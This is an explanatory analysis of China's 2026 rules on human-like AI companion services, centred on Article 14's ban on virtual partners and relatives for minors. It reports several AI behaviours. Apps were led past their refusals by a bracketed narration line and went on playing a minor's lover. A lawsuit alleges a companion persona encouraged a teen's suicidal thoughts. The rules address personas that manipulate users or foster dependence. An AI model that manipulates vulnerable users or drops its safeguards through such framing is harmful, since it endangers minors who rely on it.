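# China's July 2026 ban on AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors

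## What are China's rules on human-like AI services?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services ("the Measures") are Chinese government rules for AI products that imitate a person and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They are the country's first dedicated rules on such services, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Most of the 32 articles apply to users of all ages and cover matters such as training data, chat records, safety reviews and penalties. Article 14 forbids companies to offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any other "virtual intimate relationship".

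### Companion apps and personas

A companion app is a chat program whose main product is a character to talk to. Users can create a persona, an AI character with a set identity and personality, by choosing a name, a portrait and a voice and writing a short biography (for example, a sarcastic medical student who has known the user since primary school). They can also pick a persona that the company or another user has made. Each time the user writes, the app sends the biography and the recent conversation to a large language model, an AI system that generates text, which replies in character. If the app also stores notes on earlier conversations, the persona can ask the next morning how the user's exam went. Chinese apps call a persona an "agent" (智能体), which is confusing because English-language writing on AI mostly uses that word for programs that carry out tasks.

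Well-known Chinese companion apps include Maoxiang, from ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin; Xingye, from the AI developer MiniMax; and Zhumengdao, which grew out of the online-fiction business of the internet company Tencent. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao are general assistants, used for tasks such as looking things up, drafting letters and planning trips, but they also offered personas. Around the time the Measures took effect, all three companies announced that they were suspending these features, Xinhua reported.

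A second-year middle school pupil described the appeal of such characters to 钟 (2026) for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily. The pupil said that there was no fear of blame when talking to an AI, and that it took in whatever was said and answered patiently. An ordinary search engine doesn't offer this kind of exchange, which the Measures single out as "emotional interaction".

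### Who issued the Measures, and what force they have

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is the lead issuer of the rules. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the other four issuers: the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning body), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security, and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Article 4 puts the CAC in charge of coordination and leaves each of the others to act within its own field. Their local offices have matching duties, so a provider (the company or other body that offers the service) will often deal with a provincial regulator before a national one.

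Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed for the Legal Daily (法治日报) article *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), classes the Measures as departmental rules. These rank fairly low in China's national legislation. Below the constitution come statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its standing committee, then administrative regulations issued by the State Council (the central government's cabinet), and then the rules of individual ministries and agencies. A departmental rule may not contradict the layers above it. Under the Legislation Law, it also may not put new duties on citizens or companies unless a statute or a State Council act provides a basis.

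Because the Measures are departmental rules, Article 1 lists the higher laws on which they rest, and the fines in Article 30 are small for companies of this size. The maximum is 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) in serious cases or where a provider refuses to correct a violation, and 200,000 yuan where the violation has endangered life or health and done harm. These limits match those set for departmental rules by a 2021 State Council notice. Under Article 30, if a statute or administrative regulation already punishes the same conduct, that law applies instead, and the penalty can be heavier.

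Although the Measures are titled "interim", Article 32 gives a starting date and no end date. The 2023 rules on generative AI, also titled "interim", still apply. Latham & Watkins list those rules as background to the Measures, along with rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis" (artificially generated or altered media), in force since January 2023. The Measures add to all three sets of rules without replacing any, so a companion app still has to register its algorithm, label its output and moderate its content.

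In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, a November 2026 column in Legal Daily (法治日报), the legal scholar Chen Zihan discusses why a fourth set of rules was necessary. Chen says Chinese regulation has moved from the ingredients of AI (data, algorithms, networks) to its content, and now to the relationship between user and machine. Content rules apply to finished items, which a company can check, label or delete one at a time. But many messages may each be harmless and still add up to emotional manipulation, which a filter that examines single messages will not catch. The argument is good, if limited, and it fits the way the Measures treat minors. Article 8 forbids certain content, while Article 14 forbids a type of service, whatever any single message contains.

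A CAC official told the press that the Measures aim to promote the healthy development of human-like AI services as well as to protect national security, public interests and individual rights, Jiang (2026) reported for China Daily in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The Measures also encourage providers to expand into fields including care for young children and company for the elderly, according to 郭 (2026) in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, so the government wants companies to serve children as well as protect them.

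### What Article 2 covers

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that use AI to offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction by imitating a human's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication. This interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. These services are called "anthropomorphic services" for short.

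A service must meet every part of the definition to be covered, as 张 (2026) points out in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼*, a commentary written shortly before the Measures took effect. Imitation of a person is the easiest part to satisfy. A talking cat persona would presumably satisfy it if the cat has a human temperament and chats like a friend. A pleasant voice alone is not enough to bring a service under the Measures, since a navigation system may have one but offer no emotional interaction.

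The more important limit is the word "sustained". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats it as the feature that separates a one-off chat with a customer-service bot, which is outside the Measures, from long-term companionship, which is their main target. The CAC's December 2025 draft for comment lacked the word and so covered more services. The final text sets no threshold in days, hours or messages. A week of nightly conversations probably counts, but it is unclear whether a single long evening does.

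The third part is the audience. Latham & Watkins infer from the word "public" that tools for a company's internal use, or for research and development, probably fall outside the Measures. They also note that the 2023 rules on generative AI expressly cover foreign providers, while the Measures don't mention them, and they think the Measures are unlikely to cover services run from abroad. On that reading, the Measures don't cover a foreign companion app that a teenager in Shanghai reaches by getting around the national internet filters.

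Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, learning and education, and scientific research, but only where the service involves no sustained emotional interaction. A homework app that marks essays is outside the Measures. If its maker adds a devoted "big sister" who asks about the pupil's day every evening, the app no longer qualifies for the education exclusion and comes close to offering a virtual relative.

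General assistants are hard to classify. 张's test is whether the core of a service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship. According to the commentary, that test may not hold up when people confide in general-purpose chatbots that were not designed as companions, a problem it calls "functional drift". Article 22 of the Measures requires providers to conduct a security assessment and file it with the provincial regulator both when they launch an anthropomorphic service and when they add related functions. This suggests that a single feature can bring part of a larger product into scope, so a persona inside Doubao would count even though Doubao as a whole is mainly a tool. Article 2 does not settle whether the rules cover a plain assistant when a teenager tells it about a miserable day at school, night after night. No persona is involved, but the exchange may well be emotional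 and sustained.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in the journal of Sun Yat-sen University, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the core concepts in the Measures need a tighter definition that combines a general formula with a list of examples. They also want the Measures to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. This matters because the Measures put duties on "the provider" without defining the term, and the company that runs a companion app may rent its language model from another firm.

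Article 2 defines the scope by what a service does, so the Measures can cover robots and talking toys as well as phone apps. In late June 2026, one manufacturer said it had taken more than 13,000 orders for a life-size humanoid robot before the launch event ended, according to 法治日报. The lawyers in that article discuss the Measures as rules that makers of companion robots have to meet. Covering toys could matter more than covering apps for young children, who may own a talking toy years before they own a phone.

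### Who counts as a minor, and the older laws

The Measures do not define "minor", but the Law on the Protection of Minors defines it as a citizen under 18. The legislature overhauled that 1991 law in 2020 and added a chapter on the internet. The chapter forbids companies to offer minors products that induce addiction, and it requires games, livestreaming, video and social networking services to build in controls on time, access and spending.

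The State Council set out more detailed rules in the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since 1 January 2024. These require the same kinds of service to provide a minor mode, a restricted version for users under 18, and require companies that handle minors' personal information to audit their compliance every year. Article 1 of the Measures lists the 2024 Regulations among its legal bases, along with the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The full Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, shows that the list does not name the Law on the Protection of Minors. But the list is open-ended, and the 2024 Regulations are based on that law.

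A second age threshold, 14, comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's or guardian's consent before a company may process it. Article 17 of the Measures repeats that requirement. Under Article 14, minors need a guardian's consent to use a permitted anthropomorphic service only if they are under 14.

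Much of what the Measures require for minors was already familiar to Chinese internet companies from games and video. The older laws mainly limit how long minors use a service, how much they spend and what they see. They seldom ban minors from a whole kind of service, although the 2020 statute does bar livestreaming companies from giving broadcaster accounts to children under 16. Neither the statute nor the 2024 Regulations mention AI companions, so the ban in Article 14 is new. It is also stricter than the livestreaming rule because it covers everyone under 18.

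Press accounts do not always put the provisions in the right place. An explainer in the Southern Metropolis Daily by 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, lists the ban on virtual partners under Article 8. These are the articles that bear most directly on minors:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 8 | Providers may not generate content for minors that may lead them to copy unsafe acts, provoke extreme emotions or encourage bad habits. |
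| 12 | Providers must have users register and give necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. |
| 13 | Providers must respond to extreme emotions, and must intervene and alert the guardian or emergency contact when a user's life or health is clearly at risk. |
| 14 | Providers may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships; they must identify minors, run a minor mode and get a guardian's consent for other services to under-14s. |
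| 17 | Providers need a guardian's consent to process the personal information of under-14s, and must audit their handling of all minors' data. |
| 18 | Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and must give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. |
| 30 | Regulators apply existing penalties first; otherwise they may warn, order corrections, suspend services and impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan. |

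## What does the ban forbid, and what does it leave open?

The first paragraph of Article 14 contains two rules. A provider may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other services of "virtual intimate relationship" (虚拟亲密关系). A provider that offers any other anthropomorphic service to a child under 14 must first get the consent of a parent or other guardian. The People's Daily reproduced the Chinese text in *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), where the two rules form one sentence, separated by a semicolon. The Measures do not define "relative", "partner" or "intimate relationship", so the scope of the ban depends largely on how one reads that sentence.

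### Who the ban binds

In City-Yuwa's translation, the duties in Article 14 and the penalties in Article 30 all fall on the provider. If a 15-year-old signs up with a parent's ID number and starts an AI romance, neither the teenager nor the parent who lent the ID violates the Measures, though the teenager may break the app's terms of use.

Local authorities have kept to this division. In September 2026, Fujian province's consumer council called the ban a rigid red line and told platforms and AI service operators to observe it, according to *福建省消委会发布专项警示* (2026), a report on a Quanzhou news site. Chengdu, which has more than three million minors, has written the ban into its child-protection rules, in force from 1 January 2027. Those rules forbid providers from offering minors virtual intimate relationships, according to the China News Service report *成都新规获批* (2026). Parents have separate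 and softer duties, such as supervising their children online and using minor modes.

Users create many of the personas, which raises the question of who "provides" them. If a 20-year-old publishes a jealous-boyfriend persona and a 14-year-old opens it, the company is the obvious provider because it runs the model and delivers the conversation. The Measures put no duty on the persona's author. The CAC's April 2026 draft rules on digital humans (AI characters with a visible human form) take a different approach. According to Han Kun's briefing, people who use a digital-human service to present a character would have to disclose that it is artificial and review content, just as the provider would.

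The final text does not limit "provider" to legal persons such as companies, so a student who puts a homemade girlfriend bot online for anyone to use would probably count as one. The December 2025 draft had no such limit either, as two other Han Kun lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*.

### What counts as offering a service

A company that lists an AI boyfriend in its minor mode plainly offers one to minors, even if the service is free, because Article 14 has no payment condition. It is less clear how the article applies when a child poses as an adult to get into the adult version.

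Article 14 contains no word such as "knowingly", so its first paragraph, taken alone, would put the company in breach whenever a child went undetected. But the third paragraph requires the company to take "effective measures" to identify minors and to move those it identifies into minor mode, which suggests that the drafters expected some children to go unnoticed at first. The Administrative Penalty Law supports this reading, because it exempts a party that can prove it was not at fault from administrative penalties, unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Most likely, then, a company with sound checks would not be penalised if a determined teenager got past them, but a company that only asks users to tick a box could be. Regulators have to decide how sound the checks must be.

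The ban covers a type of service, so a single flirtatious reply from an AI history tutor probably does not breach it, although the reply may breach the content rules in Article 8. The second half of the sentence supports this reading because it refers to "other" anthropomorphic services, which implies that a virtual intimate relationship is itself one. If so, it has to meet the general definition in Article 2, which requires sustained emotional interaction.

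### Which relationships the ban covers

"Relative" is the easier of the two named examples to interpret. Nothing in Article 14 limits the word to parents. China's Civil Code defines relatives as spouses, blood relatives and relatives by marriage, and it lists siblings and grandparents among close relatives. The December 2025 draft of the Measures named the Civil Code among its legal bases. The final text drops it from that list and does not refer to its definition, but everyday Chinese usage is much the same.

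In ordinary speech, "partner" (伴侣) covers husbands and wives as well as boyfriends and girlfriends. It is not a technical term of Chinese family law, which uses a different word for a spouse. English reports can make the term seem broader than it is. The state broadcaster CGTN began its report by saying that the rules banned "virtual companions or romantic partners" for minors, which would cover almost every persona. Later, the same report correctly gives the examples as relatives and romantic partners.

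The word "intimate" may also mislead an English reader, because it often has a sexual connotation. It can't have one here, since the first example is a relative. An AI boyfriend that only asks about homework and says good night is still a virtual partner.

The character 等 follows the two examples and can either close the list or leave it open. In 2004 conference minutes on administrative cases, the Supreme People's Court treated lists of this form as open, but added that the unnamed items must resemble the named ones. Under that approach, regulators could extend the ban to a godmother or a sworn brother, who has no legal tie to the child but plays a similar role to a relative. They would have more trouble extending it to a sports coach.

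UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, told the Southern Metropolis Daily for *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that its robots offer "companionship" and not an "intimate relationship", and that they are not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. It also said that it sells them to adults, to whom the ban does not apply. A company that wanted to sell such a robot for children would also have to ensure that it did not act as a virtual relative, which the ban forbids but UBTech's list leaves out.

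### Consent and the age tiers

Guardians cannot exempt a child from the ban. A mother who would rather have her 16-year-old talk to an AI boyfriend than to strangers online cannot authorise it, because the consent rule applies only to "other" services, meaning those that don't offer virtual intimate relationships. Latham & Watkins accordingly call the ban an "absolute prohibition" for all minors.

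The result is odder when the persona is based on the child's own parent. A father who works in another province might want an app to chat with his daughter every evening in his voice, as her father. On any ordinary reading, that is a virtual relative, and the father's consent does not exempt it. If the app only reads bedtime stories in his voice, there is probably no sustained emotional interaction, so Article 14 does not apply.

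| User's age | Virtual partner, relative or other intimate relationship | Any other anthropomorphic service |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | Banned, even with a guardian's consent | Allowed with a guardian's consent, under the rules for minors |
| 14 to 17 | Banned, even with a guardian's consent | Allowed without a guardian's consent, under the rules for minors |
| 18 and over | Allowed, under the general rules | Allowed, under the general rules |

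Article 14 does not specify what form consent must take, such as whether a text message from a parent's phone is enough. CGTN wrote of "explicit consent", but the word "explicit" does not appear in the article's sentence on consent. Article 17 separately requires consent for personal information. A provider will presumably use one form for both, but a parent might accept that a child talks to a storytelling persona and still object to what the company does with the recordings.

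Unlike the consent rule, the ban applies unchanged up to the age of 18, so it treats a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. 钟 nevertheless describes the Measures as avoiding a one-size-fits-all approach to minors, which is fair for everything outside the ban, where the main protections are minor modes and reminders. 董 and 汪 object to age being the only criterion for all these rules and would also consider a user's mental condition.

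Adults may have virtual partners, but the general rules limit how providers can design them. Article 8 forbids catering to users so heavily that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, as well as emotional manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions. Under Article 10, providers may not make replacing social contact or fostering addiction a goal of the service. For example, an AI wife that begs a man not to meet his friends would be a problem under these rules whatever his age. For users under 18, any virtual intimate relationship is banned, and regulators do not have to show dependence or manipulation.

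### Zhang Linghan's test

Zhang Linghan, who heads the institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, distinguishes companionship from tool use by the word "sustained" (持续性). Zhang told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the test is whether the persona provides emotional interaction that continues over time.

Zhang worries most about a persona that is built as a tool but acquires what Zhang calls "emotional memory" and drifts into companionship over time. Such a persona breaks the rules. Emotional memory presumably means stored notes on the user's moods and confidences, beyond the facts needed for a task. An assistant can remember that a pupil is studying quadratic equations and still be a tool, but it has begun to behave like a companion if it remembers that the pupil cried on Tuesday and raises it unprompted on Wednesday.

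This test is useful because an inspector can see in the product whether an app stores such notes and brings them up again. But it only determines whether a service falls under the Measures at all. A persona can become a companion without being a partner or a relative, and such a companion may be lawful for a 15-year-old. The breach Zhang has in mind is probably running an anthropomorphic service without the required security assessment and other safeguards.

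The test also has no numerical threshold. Zhang calls the vague thresholds the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures, which set no quantitative standard for when a service induces addiction or when a user's distress calls for human intervention. "Sustained" is similarly vague. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) calls the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" murky and notes that the rules leave much of the judgment to providers. Some of these gaps may close later. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told 郭 that the next steps include more detailed supervision measures and supporting technical standards.

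### Older brothers and dead grandparents

Until such standards exist, readers can assess any persona by asking whether the service involves sustained emotional interaction, whether the relationship resembles one with a partner or relative, and whether the user is a minor. The answers below for particular cases are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

An AI "older brother" seems clearly covered by the ban if the app presents it as the child's brother and it keeps up an emotional exchange, because a brother is a relative in law and in ordinary speech. Some companies seem to have read "relative" more narrowly. *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (何, 2026) reports tests of ten apps just before the Measures took effect. Several apps that refused to play a parent agreed to play an older sibling. The text of the Measures does not support that distinction between parents and siblings.

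The Chinese word for older brother, *gege* (哥哥), is ambiguous because people also use it for an unrelated young man, and sometimes for a boyfriend. A child may call a football-coach persona *gege* out of politeness. The word alone should not make the coach a virtual relative, so regulators will have to look at the role the persona plays. If the coach replies that they are family now and that the child can always come home to him, it is no longer convincing to treat *gege* as just a polite form of address.

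Article 14 makes no exception for personas modelled on real people, living or dead, so an AI grandmother that talks to a bereaved 12-year-old every night counts as a virtual relative, even if the family wants the child to have it. A recreated grandparent is an easier case legally but a harder one emotionally. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes Chinese users rebuilding deceased relatives with customised voices and personalities, and Just Security found users mourning such personas when the big platforms closed their persona features.

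A therapeutic purpose probably makes no difference either. Article 31 requires providers whose services involve health care to follow the health authorities' rules as well, without lifting any other requirement. So a grief counsellor could not rely on it as an exemption to use such a persona with a child.

The wording leaves room for products that do not pretend to be the relative, such as an archive that plays the grandmother's recordings or answers questions about her life in the third person. It is also unclear whether a company has offered the service to a minor if a mother talks to the recreated grandmother on her own adult account while her son sits beside her and joins in.

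The December 2025 draft would have barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives, but the final Article 15 contains no such rule. A 75-year-old widower may therefore talk to an AI version of his wife, although virtual relatives are banned for minors.

### Best friends and affectionate tutors

A best friend is neither a partner nor a relative, so the ban covers AI best friends only if friendship counts as another "virtual intimate relationship". One reason to include friendship is that teenagers may share more secrets with a best friend than with a sibling. Another is that an AI friend who is always available could displace human friends more directly than an AI uncle would.

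The structure of Article 14 suggests that the ban does not cover virtual friends. The consent rule for under-14s implies that some services with sustained emotional interaction remain lawful for children, and few would probably be left if the ban covered friends as well as relatives and partners. Friendship is also the most obvious thing for a companion app to offer, so drafters who wanted to ban it would probably have named it.

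Companies have acted on this narrower reading. The Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) found that Xingye's minor mode has a study persona set in a library, where the user can choose to befriend a top student. A pupil told the Beijing News for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) that one app mostly suggested romance plots in its adult mode and friendship plots in its minor mode. Company practice doesn't bind regulators, who could still object to a "friend" who demands exclusivity or sulks when the child goes out, either as a relationship much like a partner's or under Article 8's rule against inducing dependence.

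A tutoring service may change category while a child is using it. Under Zhang's test, a program that explains fractions loses the education exclusion once it starts asking about the pupil's day and remembering the answers. The provider then needs a guardian's consent if the pupil is 12, but not if the pupil is 15.

Affection alone does not bring the tutor under the ban. Human teachers can be fond of their pupils without becoming relatives or partners, and the same should hold for a persona that praises and encourages. The ban applies once the tutor takes on a partner's role, for instance by telling the pupil that it is in love with them and wants to be together. This should hold even if nobody at the company planned it, because Article 14 does not require intent. Language models can drift into such talk over a long conversation, and the wording does not settle how much drift is allowed or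 how much a company must catch. One declaration of love that the app corrects the next day is hard to call a service.

### An assistant that a teenager treats as a girlfriend

The ban concerns what the provider supplies, so a user's attachment is not enough to create a breach. If a 16-year-old boy asks a general assistant with no persona to be his girlfriend, and it declines and goes on helping with his chemistry, the company has not offered him a virtual partner, even if he is strongly attached to the assistant.

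If the assistant agrees and is still answering as his girlfriend three weeks later, the two available tests lead to different results. Under 张's test, which is based on a service's core purpose, the Measures would not apply to a general assistant. They would apply under Zhang Linghan's test, which is based on whether the emotional interaction continues, because it clearly has.

The second answer fits the purpose of Article 14 better. To the boy, the assistant does everything a purpose-built girlfriend persona would do, and the company could have prevented it with an instruction to the model. But the first answer is closer to what the largest companies did in July 2026. Just Security observes that they removed custom personas and left their general assistants untouched. That makes sense only if they believed a plain assistant was outside the rules, or at least safe enough. This is the most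 important question the text leaves to regulators, because far more teenagers have a general assistant on their phones than a companion app.

### Romance games and stories

Romance games aimed at women, known as otome games (乙女游戏), offered virtual boyfriends long before language models existed. *4个虚拟伴侣，让这位社会学家重新思考亲密关系* (彭, 2026) profiles the sociologist Ding Yu, who spent four years studying virtual lovers by having relationships with several herself. One was Li Shen, a surgeon in the game *Love and Deepspace* (恋与深空), which has more than 50 million players worldwide. In one mode, he sits at his own screen while the player works and occasionally looks up to suggest a rest. Another was a 35-year-old boyfriend whom Ding designed on Doubao and talked to about poetry.

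For a minor, the Doubao boyfriend would clearly be a virtual partner. The surgeon is a less clear case, even though a player may care about him just as much. In a conventional romance game, writers script the lines in advance and the program selects among them, which is probably not the imitation of a person by AI that Article 2 requires. Such a game is still subject to the separate rules on minors and gaming. If the studio connected the same character to a language model, so that he answered freely and remembered the player's worries, he would become a virtual partner under Article 14. It is unclear from the wording whether the ban covers games that use AI only to voice a fixed script or to vary it slightly.

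The last case is a romance that the child writes. If a 13-year-old girl asks an AI to help with a novel about two lovers, she is the author and the AI is not acting as anyone's partner, so Article 14 does not apply, though the content rules still do. If she plays the heroine herself, night after night, and the AI plays the man who loves her, the fiction makes little difference, because the AI is declaring love to her as a virtual partner would.

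The provider cannot defend itself by saying that she came up with the plot, because Article 14 does not distinguish between relationships the app proposes and those the user requests. 何 got several apps past an initial refusal by adding a line of narration in brackets saying that the two characters had since fallen in love. A company whose app accepts such a line from a known minor and goes on playing the lover is probably in breach. Regulators would have more trouble applying the ban to a long adventure story in which the heroine marries the prince only after many chapters.

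## Why did China choose a ban, and how strong is the evidence of harm?

The CAC's first published draft of the rules, released for comment on 27 December 2025, would have let a child have an AI partner if a parent agreed. The final text of 10 April 2026 replaced parental consent with a ban. Officials and state media have said a good deal about why AI companions worry them, but much less about why the rule changed. Most of the research they cite is about AI use in general, and very little is about romance or pretend families.

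### From parental consent to a ban

Article 12 of the December draft would have let providers offer "emotional companionship services" to minors with a guardian's "explicit consent". The draft does not define the term, but *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) suggests it refers to AI companions. Providers would also have had to give guardians real-time safety alerts, a summary of the child's use, and ways to block particular personas, limit time and prevent spending. The article did not distinguish between an AI girlfriend and an AI friend, so a parent could have approved either.

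The draft banned virtual relatives only for elderly users. That ban, in Article 13, also covered virtual versions of people in certain other relationships with the user. The final text dropped it.

| Situation | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative for a minor | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Banned |
| Other AI companion, user under 14 | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Allowed with a guardian's consent |
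| Other AI companion, user aged 14 to 17 | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Allowed without a guardian's consent |
| Virtual relative for an elderly user | Banned | Allowed |

The final text is only partly stricter than the draft. Under the draft, a 15-year-old who wanted an AI friend needed a parent's permission, which is no longer required. The final text also encourages childcare services, while the draft's list of encouraged uses included company for the elderly but nothing for children. The drafters seem to have decided that some AI company is good for children and some is unacceptable, and that parents should not decide which is which.

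It is not clear why regulators switched to a ban. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took comments until 25 January 2026, and by April four other government bodies had joined it as issuers, but their discussions are not public. The general aims a CAC official gave the press don't explain the switch, and the CAC does not seem to have explained it elsewhere.

One plausible reason is that a guardian consent rule would have been awkward to apply. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a commentary on the draft, describes a hypothetical 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years. A parent who believes the teenager is addicted demands that the company delete the whole chat history, as the draft allowed, but the teenager objects. The company would also have needed two consents for the same data, one from the teenager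 under the Personal Information Protection Law and one from the guardian under the draft. Dropping the consent rule for over-14s removes part of this problem, and a flat ban means that companies don't have to ask parents to approve a child's AI romantic partner.

Consent also works only if parents pay attention. The China Youth Daily article *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of Chinese pupils in which 67.9% of families had no rules on AI use. Many of these parents would probably have ticked a consent box without reading it. This is a good argument against relying on consent, but there is no evidence that it persuaded the drafters.

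The drafters' decision to drop the rule on the elderly is harder to explain. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that both children and older adults are more prone to become attached to AI, because it is always available and endlessly patient. Vulnerability alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why only minors kept their protection. The drafters may have thought that older adults could decide for themselves whether to use AI companions. They may also have wanted to leave room for the companion AI industry, since a 2025 State Council policy calls for developing it faster.

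### The reasons officials and state media gave

The CAC released the draft with an official interpretation by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Li named three kinds of risk, according to Geopolitechs. Companion services hold users' most private thoughts, which others could misuse or leak. Very human-like designs can lead to irrational dependence and withdrawal from other people. Weak age checks and content filters can endanger the mental health and even physical safety of vulnerable users.

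Li supported this with foreign cases, including Italy's penalties against the companion app Replika, which the data protection authority ordered to improve its age checks, and the lawsuits against the American platform Character.AI. In the best-known suit, a Florida mother alleged that her teenage son, who died by suicide, had become deeply attached to a persona that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether the persona contributed to his death. Singer and Sheehan report that this case often comes up in Chinese policy discussions, and that no incident in China had received comparable publicity by February 2026.

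They also place the rules in a longer campaign against internet and gaming addiction among the young, which had already produced strict limits on minors' gaming time and a compulsory minor mode. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body added dependence on human-like AI to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. This history readily explains the time reminders and guardian controls, but it explains the ban less well, because China has usually responded to excessive gaming by rationing playing time.

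The most direct defence of the ban is an April 2026 People's Daily commentary by Jin Yu, who accuses companies of exploiting children's wish to be cared for in order to win traffic and profit. Jin argues that virtual partners that grant every request keep minors in a comfort zone, where they waste study time, lose social skills and fail to learn how to cope with rejection. Some apps also contain sexual or violent material or steal personal data. Jin adds that many minor modes existed only for show, because companies did not insist on checking identity and teenagers could easily get around the restrictions.

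Jin's case is almost entirely about partners. Jin mentions virtual relatives when quoting the rule but gives no separate reason for banning them. The closest thing to a reason comes from Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, who told Zhong that a child's real family relationships may suffer if the child relies on an AI for emotional needs and even value judgments. Yao also thinks that a companion that constantly adjusts itself to the child teaches false expectations of other people. That concern would apply to an AI mother, but also to an AI best friend, which the ban probably doesn't cover.

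Zhang Linghan, the AI law scholar, similarly told a Chinese news magazine that users who invest emotionally in such services can become dependent and get worse at settling conflicts and forming deep relationships, according to Sixth Tone. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), the Fudan researcher Xin Yanyan compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin finds that the American laws mostly let users decide how close to get to an AI and intervene for extreme dangers such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and damage to real relationships as something the state should prevent, and on that view a teenager who is content with an AI boyfriend but has stopped seeing friends has already been harmed.

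These arguments explain why China wanted rules, but not why it chose a ban. Li's interpretation and Xin's article were about a draft that allowed AI partners with consent, so the same concerns were compatible with either a consent requirement or a ban.

### Glow and Zhumengdao

In April 2023, MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content, Sixth Tone reported. Glow's product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users had suggestive or sexually explicit conversations with the personas they created. That figure is one manager's remark about users of all ages, and it doesn't show how many were children.

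In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC summoned Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. In a summons, the regulator calls a company to a formal meeting and tells it to correct its conduct. A penalty may or may not follow.

Both cases concerned sexual content, which regulators could act against without banning virtual partners. The cases show that companies failed to control what their personas said, but they are weak evidence that non-sexual conversations with a virtual partner harm children. They do support a practical argument for the ban. If romance personas keep producing sexual content that filters miss, a regulator may find it easier to remove the personas than to monitor every conversation.

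### What the 2025 survey asked

The figure cited most often in coverage of the Measures comes from the China Youth and Children Research Center. Between June and August 2025, a team led by Sun Hongyan surveyed 8,563 primary and secondary pupils. Sun's article, *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力* (2026), describes a multi-stage random sample of urban and rural schoolchildren in Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning. The sample is strong by the standards of this field, so chance error is a smaller concern than the wording of the questions.

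Xinhua reported that more than 20% of the pupils "only wanted to chat with AI". In Sun's article, the word "only" is missing from that item and present in the two beside it:

| Statement, as Sun gives it | Share | How others reported it |
|---|---|---|
| "Want to chat with AI, don't want to chat with real people" | 21.5% | Xinhua, the People's Daily and the China Youth Daily add "only" |
| "When I have a question, only want to ask AI, not the teacher" | 29.3% | Rarely reported |
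| "When something is troubling me, only want to ask AI" | 46.4% | 钟 has pupils "choosing to turn to AI", without "only" |

The press thus made the first statement stronger and the third one weaker. The difference is not enormous, because a child who doesn't want to talk to real people is cause for worry with or without the "only". But the 21.5% figure is the share of children who agreed with a statement about what they would like, not the share who have given up human conversation. A pupil could easily agree with that statement after a bad day at school.

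It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to all the pupils surveyed or only to those who use AI. A report in the People's Daily, *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (2026), gives the 46.4% as a share of pupils who use AI, who made up 61.7% of the sample. If that is correct, the figure is equivalent to about 29% of all the pupils. For the 21.5%, the report refers only to "children". If that also means AI users, the share of all pupils is about 13%.

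The figures on what pupils use AI for must be percentages of AI users, not of everyone surveyed. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) puts homework use at 71% "among the respondents", but only about 62% of the whole sample had used AI at all.

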